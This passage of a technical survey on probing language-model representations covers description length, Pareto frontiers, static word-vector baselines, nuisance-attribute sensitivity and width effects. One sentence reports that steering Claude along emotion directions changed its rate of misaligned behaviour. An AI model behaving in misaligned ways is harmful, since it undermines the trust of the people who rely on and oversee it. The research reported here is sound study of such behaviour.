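On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The variational code also produced larger probes for the random tags. On the first context layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

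The description-length results were also fairly stable. Over ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight cases, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of the two context layers by accuracy, but not by description length. On the first context layer, the length for the real tags varied only from 87,000 to 96,000 bits, while the length for the random tags varied from 477,000 to 790,000. Description length therefore gave a steady ranking here, but subtracting or dividing by the length for random tags would make the score depend on the choice of probe again.

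Voita and Titov say their two codes agree, and they mostly do. One exception is coreference, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On ELMo's second context layer, the online code was shorter for the trained model than for a copy with random weights above the word vectors (55,000 bits against 65,000), whereas the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model (56,800 against 54,300). Because the two codes can rank the same models differently, a protocol has to specify which one to use.

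### Dependence on the number of examples

Description length also depends on the size of the dataset. Adding 720 labels that each take 0.25 bits to encode would raise compression from 3.2 to about 7.0 for model A and from 2.5 to about 6.5 for model B, although neither model has changed.

A larger dataset can change the ranking of representations. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, repeated the ELMo tagging experiment with different amounts of data. With 461 examples, the word vectors had the shortest description length, and the first context layer's was 14% longer. With 474,838 examples, the first context layer's was 43% shorter than the word vectors'. This is consistent with Voita and Titov's stability results, because they varied the probe and the seed but kept the full dataset.

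Whitney and colleagues explain the reversal with a curve of a probe's average loss (its −log p on new examples) against the number of training examples. Description length is the area under this curve up to the chosen dataset size, and an ordinary probe score is one point on it. They propose setting a target loss, ε, and counting only the loss above it:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, loss after i examples − ε)

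In the invented example, with ε at 0.25 bits, the surplus is 30 bits for A and 45 for B, and the extra 720 labels do not change either figure. A simpler alternative is sample complexity, the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target. With ε at 0.1, a probe needed 237,967 examples on ELMo's first context layer and 474,838 on the second. On the word vectors it did not reach the target even with all the data, so the method gives only a lower bound there.

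The number of examples needed is perhaps the easiest of these scales to interpret for models of different width. Whitney and colleagues note that it still depends on the chosen task and dataset, the target loss (ε) and the probing algorithm. To set ε, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss. ε cannot be the lowest possible loss, because Pimentel and Cotterell show that the surplus description length then grows without limit as data accumulate, for probes with continuous weights.

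Compression, which the Holmes benchmark uses, partly removes the effect of dataset size and number of labels. A model's width can also affect compression through the early blocks of data, because a wider model's probe has more weights and may need more examples before it predicts well. This is a real disadvantage of wide models for anyone who has few labelled examples, but it is weak evidence about what the model itself can read from its activations.

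### Accuracy against complexity

A description length combines a probe's prediction errors and its complexity in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that this number depends on the prior, the assumption made in advance about which weights are likely, and that a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately.

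Searching for accuracy or simplicity alone leads to odd results. The data-processing argument applies to a search for accuracy alone. A search for simplicity alone favours one-hot vectors, which have one position per word and so only identify the word. In English, looking up each word's tag in the training data already gives 86% accuracy on tagging, and a very simple probe can do little more than this lookup.

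A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For example, suppose three probes have complexity and accuracy of (0.2, 0.70), (0.5, 0.80) and (0.6, 0.78). The third is more complex and less accurate than the second, so it is not Pareto optimal. The other two form the frontier. The area under the frontier, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number. With complexity running from 0 to 1, it is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.61. If complexity could run to 2, the same probes would score 1.41, so scores can only be compared if they use the same upper limit.

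The choice of complexity measure matters for comparisons between models. Pimentel and colleagues use three main kinds:

- The nuclear norm measures the overall size of a linear probe's weights. If one model's activations are ten times larger, its probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth the size, and will look simpler.
- The rank is the number of independent directions a linear probe uses. It does not depend on scale and can't exceed the number of labels, which makes it a better candidate for models of different width, although each direction still has more weights in a wider model.
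- The last kind is a probe's accuracy on its own training data after someone has shuffled the labels. It always lies between 0 and 1 and works for any probe, but it measures memorisation, which wider activations tend to make easier.

When the nuclear norm measures probe complexity, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on tagging at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task being too easy and turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to work out the grammatical tree of a whole sentence. With shuffled-label accuracy as the complexity measure, BERT had a larger hypervolume than fastText in English (0.57 against 0.40) but a slightly smaller one in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). They advise against publishing the hypervolume without the frontier it summarises, because two different frontiers can enclose the same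 area.

### Model evidence over a family of probes

Most comparisons give every model the same type of probe. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that a fair comparison lets each representation use the probe that suits it best. They score a representation and a probe design together by their evidence, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the weights the probe might have had before training:

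evidence = ∫ p(labels | activations, weights) × p(weights) d(weights)

The average penalises designs that could have fitted almost anything. Suppose there are ten yes-no labels, which allow 1,024 labellings. A flexible design that can produce all of them with equal probability has an evidence of 1/1,024. A more limited design that can produce only 16, including the correct one, with equal probability has an evidence of 1/16. Both designs contain a probe that fits perfectly, but the limited one has higher evidence because its probability is spread over fewer labellings. A design that can't fit the labels has an evidence near zero. Taking −log₂ turns the first two values into 10 bits and 4 bits, so evidence is closely related to description length, as Immer and colleagues acknowledge. The main difference is that they compute evidence for a range of designs and use the highest value as the representation's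 score.

The probes ranged from linear ones to networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, with weight penalties of varying strength, and were applied to 28 tasks. Random vectors never beat trained representations, and different representations did best with different probes. For most tasks on single words or pairs of words, the best probe for a trained representation was non-linear. For two of the four sentence tasks, a linear probe was best for every representation. FastText scored higher than BERT on tense, while BERT was better on grammatical case in every language except Turkish. Even linear probes could overfit. On German tagging with BERT, a weak penalty led to a difference between training and test results.

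These findings count against using one fixed probe for all models, because the ranking could then reflect which model happens to suit that probe. Choosing the penalty separately for each representation also corrects for much of the difference in activation scale. Extra width need not be a large disadvantage either. When Immer and colleagues gave every weight of a linear tagging probe its own penalty, the method pushed a group of weights close to zero for each representation they tested.

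If one model reaches its highest evidence with a linear probe and another with a two-layer network, equal scores do not mean that the property is equally easy to extract from both models with a linear probe. A study that uses this method should report the winning design with the score. It also has to set the range of designs and the priors on their weights by convention, and the evidence for a design depends on those priors even when the trained probe would make the same predictions.

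## Experiments on word associations and correlated attributes in the test texts

A probe's score depends on the test texts as well as on the choice of probe. Sentences about painful events use different words from sentences about pleasant ones, and restaurant reviews that praise the service usually praise the food too. A probe can score well by using either pattern, even if the model represents neither pain nor service quality as such. Selectivity corrects for memorised labels but does not detect this problem. To check for it, researchers have replaced the model's activations with much simpler inputs, edited the texts, or tested the probe on texts from another source.

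### Static word vectors in place of activations

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran published probing analyses with static word vectors instead of activations. A word's vector summarises which words tend to occur near that word, and the vector for a name or sentence is the average of its words' vectors. A probe that succeeds on these averages does so without any processing of the text in context.

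In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through three Llama-2 models. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict the place's coordinates or the person's year of death. For the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R² of 0.881, 0.896 and 0.911 on places and 0.785, 0.804 and 0.835 on years of death. Gurnee and Tegmark took this and similar results as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics.

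Barenholtz used the same names, the same split into training and test data and the same kind of probe. Three sets of static vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. The transformers did considerably better, but they also supply thousands of numbers per name against 300 for a static vector. Barenholtz therefore compressed the activations to their 300 principal components, the directions along which they vary most:

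| Representation | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Year of death R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 300 components | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, 300 components | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Compression lowers the models' scores by at most 0.03, so width explains very little of their lead. The last row shows a predictor that is given only a place's country, or a person's century, and always predicts the average for that group.

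Static vectors can locate places because places in the same region share a vocabulary. Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name rises or falls with the place's longitude. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to the names of American universities such as Purdue. Many of these words together are enough for a rough location, even though none of them is a coordinate.

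An average of word vectors can't distinguish places or people that share a name. Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, fitted to the words around links to that article. The next table covers only the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
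|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death when measured by R², but they compare less well on median error. Pythia's median error on places is about half theirs, so its equal R² must come from some very large errors, which R² weights heavily. Whether two representations match therefore depends on the metric. The entity vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Their referents are already identified, and their training text is Wikipedia, the source of the place dataset. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair competitor.

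### Countries, centuries and finer order

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their probes might only detect countries. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country but no map. A probe could still place every town at the centre of its country by weighting each country's feature by that country's latitude, and the geography would then come from the probe's training labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probes' training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give 0.5. Llama-2-70B scored 0.071 with the country in the training data and 0.164 without it. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had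 learned spatial features.

When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation failed. Llama-2-7B's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe's to −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors' to −0.03 and −0.68, all worse than guessing the average. This is a harsh test because leaving out the Americas removes nearly all far-western longitudes from the training data, so a linear probe has to extrapolate. Barenholtz also left out five blocks of death years, three of which lay between periods the probe had seen. Here R² stayed slightly above zero for the transformers (0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia) but fell below zero for GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors.

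Barenholtz argues that most of the transformers' advantage consists of putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations could also achieve. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe.

The argument is more convincing for countries than for centuries, because sorting people into centuries is much of what a timeline would do. The dates span nearly 2,800 years, so the century of a death gives its date quite precisely, and the 1.00 in the last row of the first table follows almost by definition.

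Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to the models than the overall argument suggests. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe. It ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These are higher than before the removal, presumably because the original probe mostly fitted the large differences between countries. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama's activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about position within a country that these static vectors lack, although it might come from associations with provinces or cities.

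Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding on new items does not show which kind of representation a model has, not that language models lack a model of the world. Their lead could come from better word associations or from something of a different kind, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two. The largest transformer tested had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better on unseen continents.

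The static baseline has an advantage over an untrained copy for comparing models because it is the same for every model. Subtracting it can't change a ranking, but it gives a scale for judging the differences between models. On places, Llama-2-70B scores 0.03 higher than the 7B model, while averaged word vectors score 0.50 to 0.59 without a language model.

### Pain and emotion

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 200 sentences, all ending in "I feel:". Half are about pain, and half are controls about related states such as fear or harmless bodily sensations. They computed the direction as the difference between the means of the two groups, after removing the main ways in which the control sentences vary. The direction reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out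 sentences and 0.85 to 0.94 on a second set with more rigid wording, and model size made little difference.

Using static vectors with the same sentences and method, Barenholtz got scores of 0.85 to 0.88 on the first set and 0.77 to 0.80 on the second. The gap between language models and static vectors was wider on a new comparison between pain and intense positive experiences. Every language model separated the two, but static vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71.

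How specific the direction appears to be to pain depends partly on the comparison texts. In the models, its cosine with a fear direction was only 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. But the method subtracts the average of control sentences that include fear, which pushes the pain direction away from fear. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same shift in static vectors, from about 0 to between 0.54 and 0.61. Any protocol that uses a difference of means therefore has to fix the comparison texts.

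In the October version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues reported their own test with static vectors. It gave similar separation (0.84 to 0.88) but did not reproduce other properties of the direction. The directions from the two sentence sets had a cosine of 0.61 in the language models, against 0.14 to 0.30 in static vectors. The researchers also scored conversations in which a user either mistreats the model or describes their own suffering. The language models' average score was 1.03 standard deviations higher for mistreatment, while the difference in the four sets of static vectors ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

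This is better evidence than the original separation because both kinds of conversation use similar words about suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues also changed "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", so that the user aimed nearly the same words at themselves. The pain score's rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half. The wording alone can't explain this drop, though they concede that the direction might track the current speaker's pain rather than the model's.

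In the emotion case, Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion or use its synonyms. They did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication. Static vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Even the vector for the emotion's name, used in place of a direction derived from stories, reached 0.75 to 0.80. With the word "desperate" banned, stories about desperate characters still mention lost jobs and broken marriages. There is no comparison with Claude on the same stories, so how far it would beat these figures is unknown.

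Researchers also can't use static vectors to test whether a direction affects what a model does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's preferences and its rate of misaligned behaviour by steering the model with the directions they had found.

The word-average baseline cannot predict some properties because it ignores word order. "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" have the same average, so if a dataset includes both orders equally often, the average does not indicate where the cup is. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) probed for the positions of objects in a synthetic dataset, also intervened on the representations, and reported evidence for linear models of space. Such data provide a better test for an internal map than city names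 do, provided that no other shortcut reveals the positions.

### Sensitivity to a correlated attribute

Word averages show what is available without context, but they don't show which of several correlated properties a probe responds to. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, starts with a short proof that AUROC can't show this either. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Here food is the nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the target but correlated with it. Compare two scores:

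s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.5, s₂ is 1 or 1.5 for good service and 0 or 0.5 for bad service. Every positive review still scores above every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. However, rewriting only the comments about the food changes s₂ but not s₁.

To see how often this happens, Klein trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings, using three standard methods at seven depths. Each model and setting had 70 probes. In the most correlated training data, 90% of positive examples had the nuisance attribute and 90% of negative examples lacked it. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score when an edit flips only the nuisance attribute, divided by the score gap between the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edit has no net effect, and a value of 1 means it moves the score as far as changing the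 target class would.

Crowd workers had already written the restaurant edits. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In Amazon reviews, it added or removed either a negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or a reference to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend").

Two language models then judged each pair without knowing which text had been edited. Klein kept a restaurant or biography edit only if both judges found that the target was unchanged, the nuisance had changed, the text was no less fluent and the meaning had not changed in any other major way. For the Amazon edits, Klein used word lists to check the nuisance, and both judges also had to find the opinion equally strong. The table shows the range of sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, within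 a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Edits accepted | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | 41% of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 58% of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review | First person | 68% of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

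The outputs of some probes for service sentiment move most of the way to the opposite class when only the food comments change. Choosing a more accurate probe does not reliably prevent this, since the rank correlation between AUROC and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

The judging seems adequate for these conclusions. Human labels for the restaurant reviews confirmed 94% of accepted edits, compared with 83% of all the edits judged. When Klein planted reversed opinions in accepted edits, both judges accepted at most 8% of them. Replacing neutral words with synonyms barely changed the scores. The negation edits are the least reliable, since rewriting "not good" as "bad" can strengthen an opinion, and two additional language models labelled 12% to 22% of the accepted ones as wrong.

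The two Amazon settings help identify the source of the probes' reliance on these attributes. In natural reviews, negation is much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Yet with the same artificial correlation in the training data, probes became more sensitive to first-person wording than to negation. The reliance therefore came from the probe's training set, not from an association the language model had learned from ordinary text.

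Training on decorrelated data, where the nuisance was equally common in both classes, removed most of the effect. For the biographies and Amazon reviews, probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best had sensitivities between −0.08 and 0.05. On the restaurant reviews, sensitivity still reached 0.28 for Qwen, and this average understates how far individual edits moved scores because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Balancing the data can't remove the overlap that Klein found in the activations themselves, where the directions for food and service sentiment have cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

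Researchers who can't rebalance their data can instead change how they select a probe. Klein picked the probe with the highest AUROC on development examples where the target and nuisance labels differ, such as reviews with good food and bad service. For Qwen's biographies, this lowered sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13. When the candidates also included probes trained after removing the nuisance direction from the activations, sensitivity fell to 0.03. AUROC dropped by about 0.002 or less in both cases. This method requires nuisance labels but no edited texts.

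The same data and selection rule can also produce probes that mix attributes differently in different models. When Klein picked the most accurate probe on the restaurant reviews in the usual way, sensitivity to food was 0.69 for Qwen and 0.41 for Gemma, although their best AUROCs were similar, at 0.966 and 0.979. A standard dataset would therefore not ensure that both scores measure service sentiment to the same degree. Klein tested only attributes that someone had thought to name, and only two models of similar size.

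### Testing on new corpora

A dataset can contain many correlated attributes, and nobody can write edits for all of them. Leaving out a whole data source tests some of them together. Surveys of many models apply this idea by leaving out one benchmark at a time.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed seven models that turn texts into vectors, using 6,049 essays by language learners. The essays came from nine corpora in seven languages and were labelled from beginner to advanced on the Common European Framework scale. They trained five kinds of probe at every fifth layer and compared them with a baseline that used only three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length. They scored predictions by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the labelled levels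 and penalises large misses more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

When training and test essays came from the same corpora, the probes averaged 0.587 and the baseline 0.446. On a corpus absent from training, they averaged 0.379 and 0.336, so the probes' lead shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Three of the models belong to one family, Qwen3-Embedding, and differ mainly in size. Their scores, averaged over probes and layers, were:

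| Model | Same corpora | Lead over surface features | New corpus | Lead over surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.626 | 0.180 | 0.384 | 0.048 |
| 4B | 0.661 | 0.215 | 0.372 | 0.036 |
| 8B | 0.643 | 0.197 | 0.352 | 0.016 |

The smallest model has the lowest score on familiar corpora and the highest on new ones. When each probe's best layer is used instead of the average, the 8B model scores highest in both tests, but it beats the 4B model by only 0.001 on new corpora. These data therefore don't support the claim that larger models generally represent proficiency better.

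Linear regression accounts for part of the reversal. On new corpora it averaged 0.401 for the 0.6B model, 0.323 for the 4B and 0.248 for the 8B, the last two below the surface baseline. Overfitting is a likely reason, because the regression used the same penalty for all three models and, for the widest, had to fit 4,096 weights from roughly 5,000 essays. The other probes also lost most of their lead.

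Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of particular corpora, such as topic, language and task. Differences in labelling may also partly explain the probes' loss of accuracy on new corpora. Some corpora were labelled with averaged ratings, one by ranking essays in pairs, and another by the level of the course the learner was attending. If "intermediate" means different things in different corpora, even a perfect measure of proficiency would lose accuracy on a new one. The surface baseline's score also fell, by 0.110, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

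A lead over a baseline is also a difference between two estimates, each with its own error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to detect whether Pythia models had seen benchmark questions during training. Such a probe compares suspect questions with clean ones, and it can use any difference in topic or style between the two sets, so Braun subtracted an estimate of what those surface differences contribute. Across random splits of the data, that estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution used to test the result. Accounting for this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A protocol that subtracts a surface baseline should repeat the subtraction on different splits and report the spread.

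### Predicting activations from properties

An ordinary probe reads one property at a time, so two correlated properties can both score well even if the model encodes only one of them. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of properties:

1. Describe each token by several sets of properties, such as its word identity and its grammatical role.
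2. Fit a linear regression with a penalty on large weights that predicts the activation from all the sets together.
3. Remove one set, refit the regression, and measure how much more of the activations' variance is left unexplained.

As an invented example, suppose all the properties together leave 60% of the variance unexplained. Removing grammar raises this to 62%, and removing word identity raises it to 75%. Grammar then explains 2 percentage points that the other properties don't, and word identity explains 15. Even if grammar explained nothing beyond the other properties, a probe might still predict grammar well by recognising the words.

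Conditional probing also controls for a correlated property, but only for one target at a time. The encoding probe handles several properties at once and measures their contributions on a common scale. Shen and colleagues found that word identity contributed more than grammar in BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2, a transformer for speech. But removing grammar also increased the unexplained variance in all three models, so word identity does not account for everything earlier probes had found about grammar.

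On speech, the two directions of probing gave very different results. Ordinary probes on the basic wav2vec2 model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to reconstructing the activations. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction, although an ordinary probe could still decode them better than chance.

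Each property's contribution depends on how much detail the researcher uses to describe it. Shen and colleagues represented word identity with 100-number fastText vectors. When they compressed these to 25 numbers, the contribution of word identity in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore consider it more reliable to compare one property across models than to compare different properties. A standard protocol could support such comparisons by using the same property descriptions for every model.

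A property that contributes little to the activations can still be easy to decode or important. In Barenholtz's data, a person's century explained less than 4% of the variance in the activations for historical figures, but removing that variance reduced the R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.00 in Llama. Century would rank as a minor property of these activations in an encoding probe, although an ordinary probe decodes it easily. Neither result shows whether the model uses the century when it answers a question.

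## Comparing models of different width and depth

Even with well-balanced texts, models of different sizes are hard to compare. A linear probe on a wider model has more weights to fit, and a deeper model has more layers to probe. Either difference can change the score even when two models encode a property equally well.

### How many labels a linear probe can fit

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can separate randomly labelled points without error. Take points in a plane, which correspond to activations with two numbers. A straight line can separate three points under all eight possible labellings, unless the points lie on one line. For four points it can do this under 14 of the 16 labellings, and for six points under 32 of 64. For N examples and a width of d, Cover's result amounts to:

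share of labellings a linear probe can fit = probability of at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin

The share is 100% up to d + 1 examples and exactly half at 2(d + 1). For wide activations, the drop from almost all labellings to almost none is abrupt:

| Width | Fits all labellings up to | Fits 99% at about | Fits half at | Fits 1% at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 769 examples | 1,450 | 1,538 | 1,630 |
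| 8,192 | 8,193 examples | 16,090 | 16,386 | 16,690 |

With 5,000 training examples, a probe of width 768 has practically no chance of fitting random labels perfectly, but a probe of width 8,192 can fit any labels, so its training score is not evidence about the model. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 models, with 640 to 1,280 samples per dataset. On GPT-2, whose width is 768, a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data, but the best held-out score for that model was 0.80.

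Distances between classes grow with width in the same misleading way. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured the distance between two class averages in units of the spread within each class. They used 300 examples of width 768 from two classes that did not differ. The ordinary estimate of the distance was 3.24, which would imply an AUROC of about 0.99. Estimating the difference separately on two halves of the data and combining the results reduced the estimate to 0.50.

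A probe without a weight penalty can fit random labels perfectly unless it has well over 2(d + 1) training examples, where d is the model's width. At width 8,192, that is well over 16,386 examples. Conneau and colleagues' 100,000 training sentences are plenty. Most of Ying and colleagues' datasets have roughly 1,200 claims, far too few for their Llama model, so only the penalty limited what their probes could memorise.

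A held-out score is still valid when the training set is small, but it is more sensitive to width. A wider representation gives the probe more numbers, which may carry useful information and raise the score. It also adds weights, which may fit noise and lower the score, as probably happened with linear regression in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's essay study.

### Equal widths and reduced ones

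Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, introduced Probe-Ably, a program that trains probes of many complexities and plots their accuracy and selectivity. They advise comparing representations of the same size as far as possible. A probe on a narrow representation may reach its best accuracy at a lower complexity, so a comparison that stops at simple probes can make the narrow representation look better. For the same reason they recommend testing a wide range of complexities. This takes a lot of training: five models, ten properties, two types of probe and 50 settings of each require 5,000 probes. (Users should also supply their own control labels, because by default the program draws a random label for each example, not for each word type.)

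Equal widths are easier to find between model families than within them. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed models from several families in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have a width of 4,096, and Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B both have 2,560, but the three Qwen3 models all differ in width (2,048, 2,560 and 4,096). Matching models by width therefore suits comparisons between similar-sized models from different makers, but it does not help determine whether larger models in one family encode a property better.

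The usual substitute is to reduce all activations to the same number of components, as Barenholtz did with 300 components for places and dates. Reduction to principal components can lose a property that accounts for little of the activations' variation. Cho and colleagues used partial least squares instead, which looks for the directions that vary most closely with the labels. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows held-out AUROC for four of their models:

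| Model | 1 component | 3 components | 8 components | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

All 11 models did best with between two and eight components. The number chosen affects the comparison. Qwen2.5-14B leads GPT-2 by 0.19 with three components and by 0.32 with 32. The order of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-7B also reverses, although the differences between them are about as large as the variation across data splits. A protocol should fix the number of components in advance and also report results for a few other numbers.

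Matching the number of components also does not fully remove the effect of width. Partial least squares uses the labels to set a weight for every number in the activation, for each component, so a wider model still has more weights to overfit. Reducing the activations to a few components can still help a probe generalise. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA with all 3,584 numbers in Qwen2-7B's activations, it scored 0.50, 0.47 and 0.69 on three other question sets. With five components, it scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79.

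Another approach is to keep a fixed number of the activation's original dimensions, such as the 50 that best predict the property. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell proposed this method of selection in 2020 and called it intrinsic probing. It gives every probe the same number of inputs and shows whether a few dimensions are enough. But because dimensions have no fixed meaning, comparing the best 50 partly measures how well each model's dimensions happen to line up with the property.

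Wider models also have more irrelevant positions that can look useful by chance. With 400 training examples, if all positions were independent and unrelated to the property, the strongest chance correlation with the labels would be about 0.17 at width 768 and 0.20 at width 8,192. A selection rule would therefore pick irrelevant positions more often in the wider model, and these would waste places in the probe.

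### Weight penalties and learning curves

A penalty on large weights (regularisation) limits a probe without discarding any of the activation. Hai and Li give a bound that shows why this can work at any width. Suppose the length of the probe's weight vector is at most Λ and all activations lie within a ball of radius ρ. With n training examples and probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new examples ≤ training loss + 2Λρ/√n + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

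The bound contains the product Λρ but not width, so the same cap on the weights gives a weaker guarantee for a model with larger activations. This supports Sadeghi and Becker's practice of scaling the penalty to each model. However, a strong penalty can hide a property that the model encodes weakly, and tuning the penalty for each model takes extra labelled data.

Learning curves make no attempt to equalise the probes. They show how the score changes as the training set grows. Cho and colleagues provide two such curves, for a classifier that compares an activation's distances to the two class averages:

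| Training labels | GPT-2 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 400 | – | 0.91 |

The comparison is approximate because it used five components for GPT-2 and eight for Qwen2-7B. The larger model scores higher throughout, and its score is still rising at 400 labels. A study with only 25 labels would have ranked the models correctly but found a somewhat smaller gap.

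Cho and colleagues describe GPT-2's 0.69 as 90% of its full-data score. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.69 is only about 70% of the achievable improvement over guessing. Learning curves take more computation, and if they have not levelled off, they can't show how the models would compare with unlimited data.

### Sample size and power

The test set has to be large enough too. McNemar's test compares two probes on the same test examples, using only those that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 examples, probe A alone is right on 60 and probe B alone on 40. The statistic is (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 250 examples and the same proportions, the statistic is 1, and the same two-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

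Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured the power of such comparisons (the chance that the test detects a difference). They drew test sets of 64 to 16,384 examples, each with a training set four times as large, and looked for a power of at least 0.8.

| Comparison | Task | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | detect swapped words | 256 |
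| GloVe vectors with and without added noise (variance 0.1) | tense | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe | tense | 4,096 |
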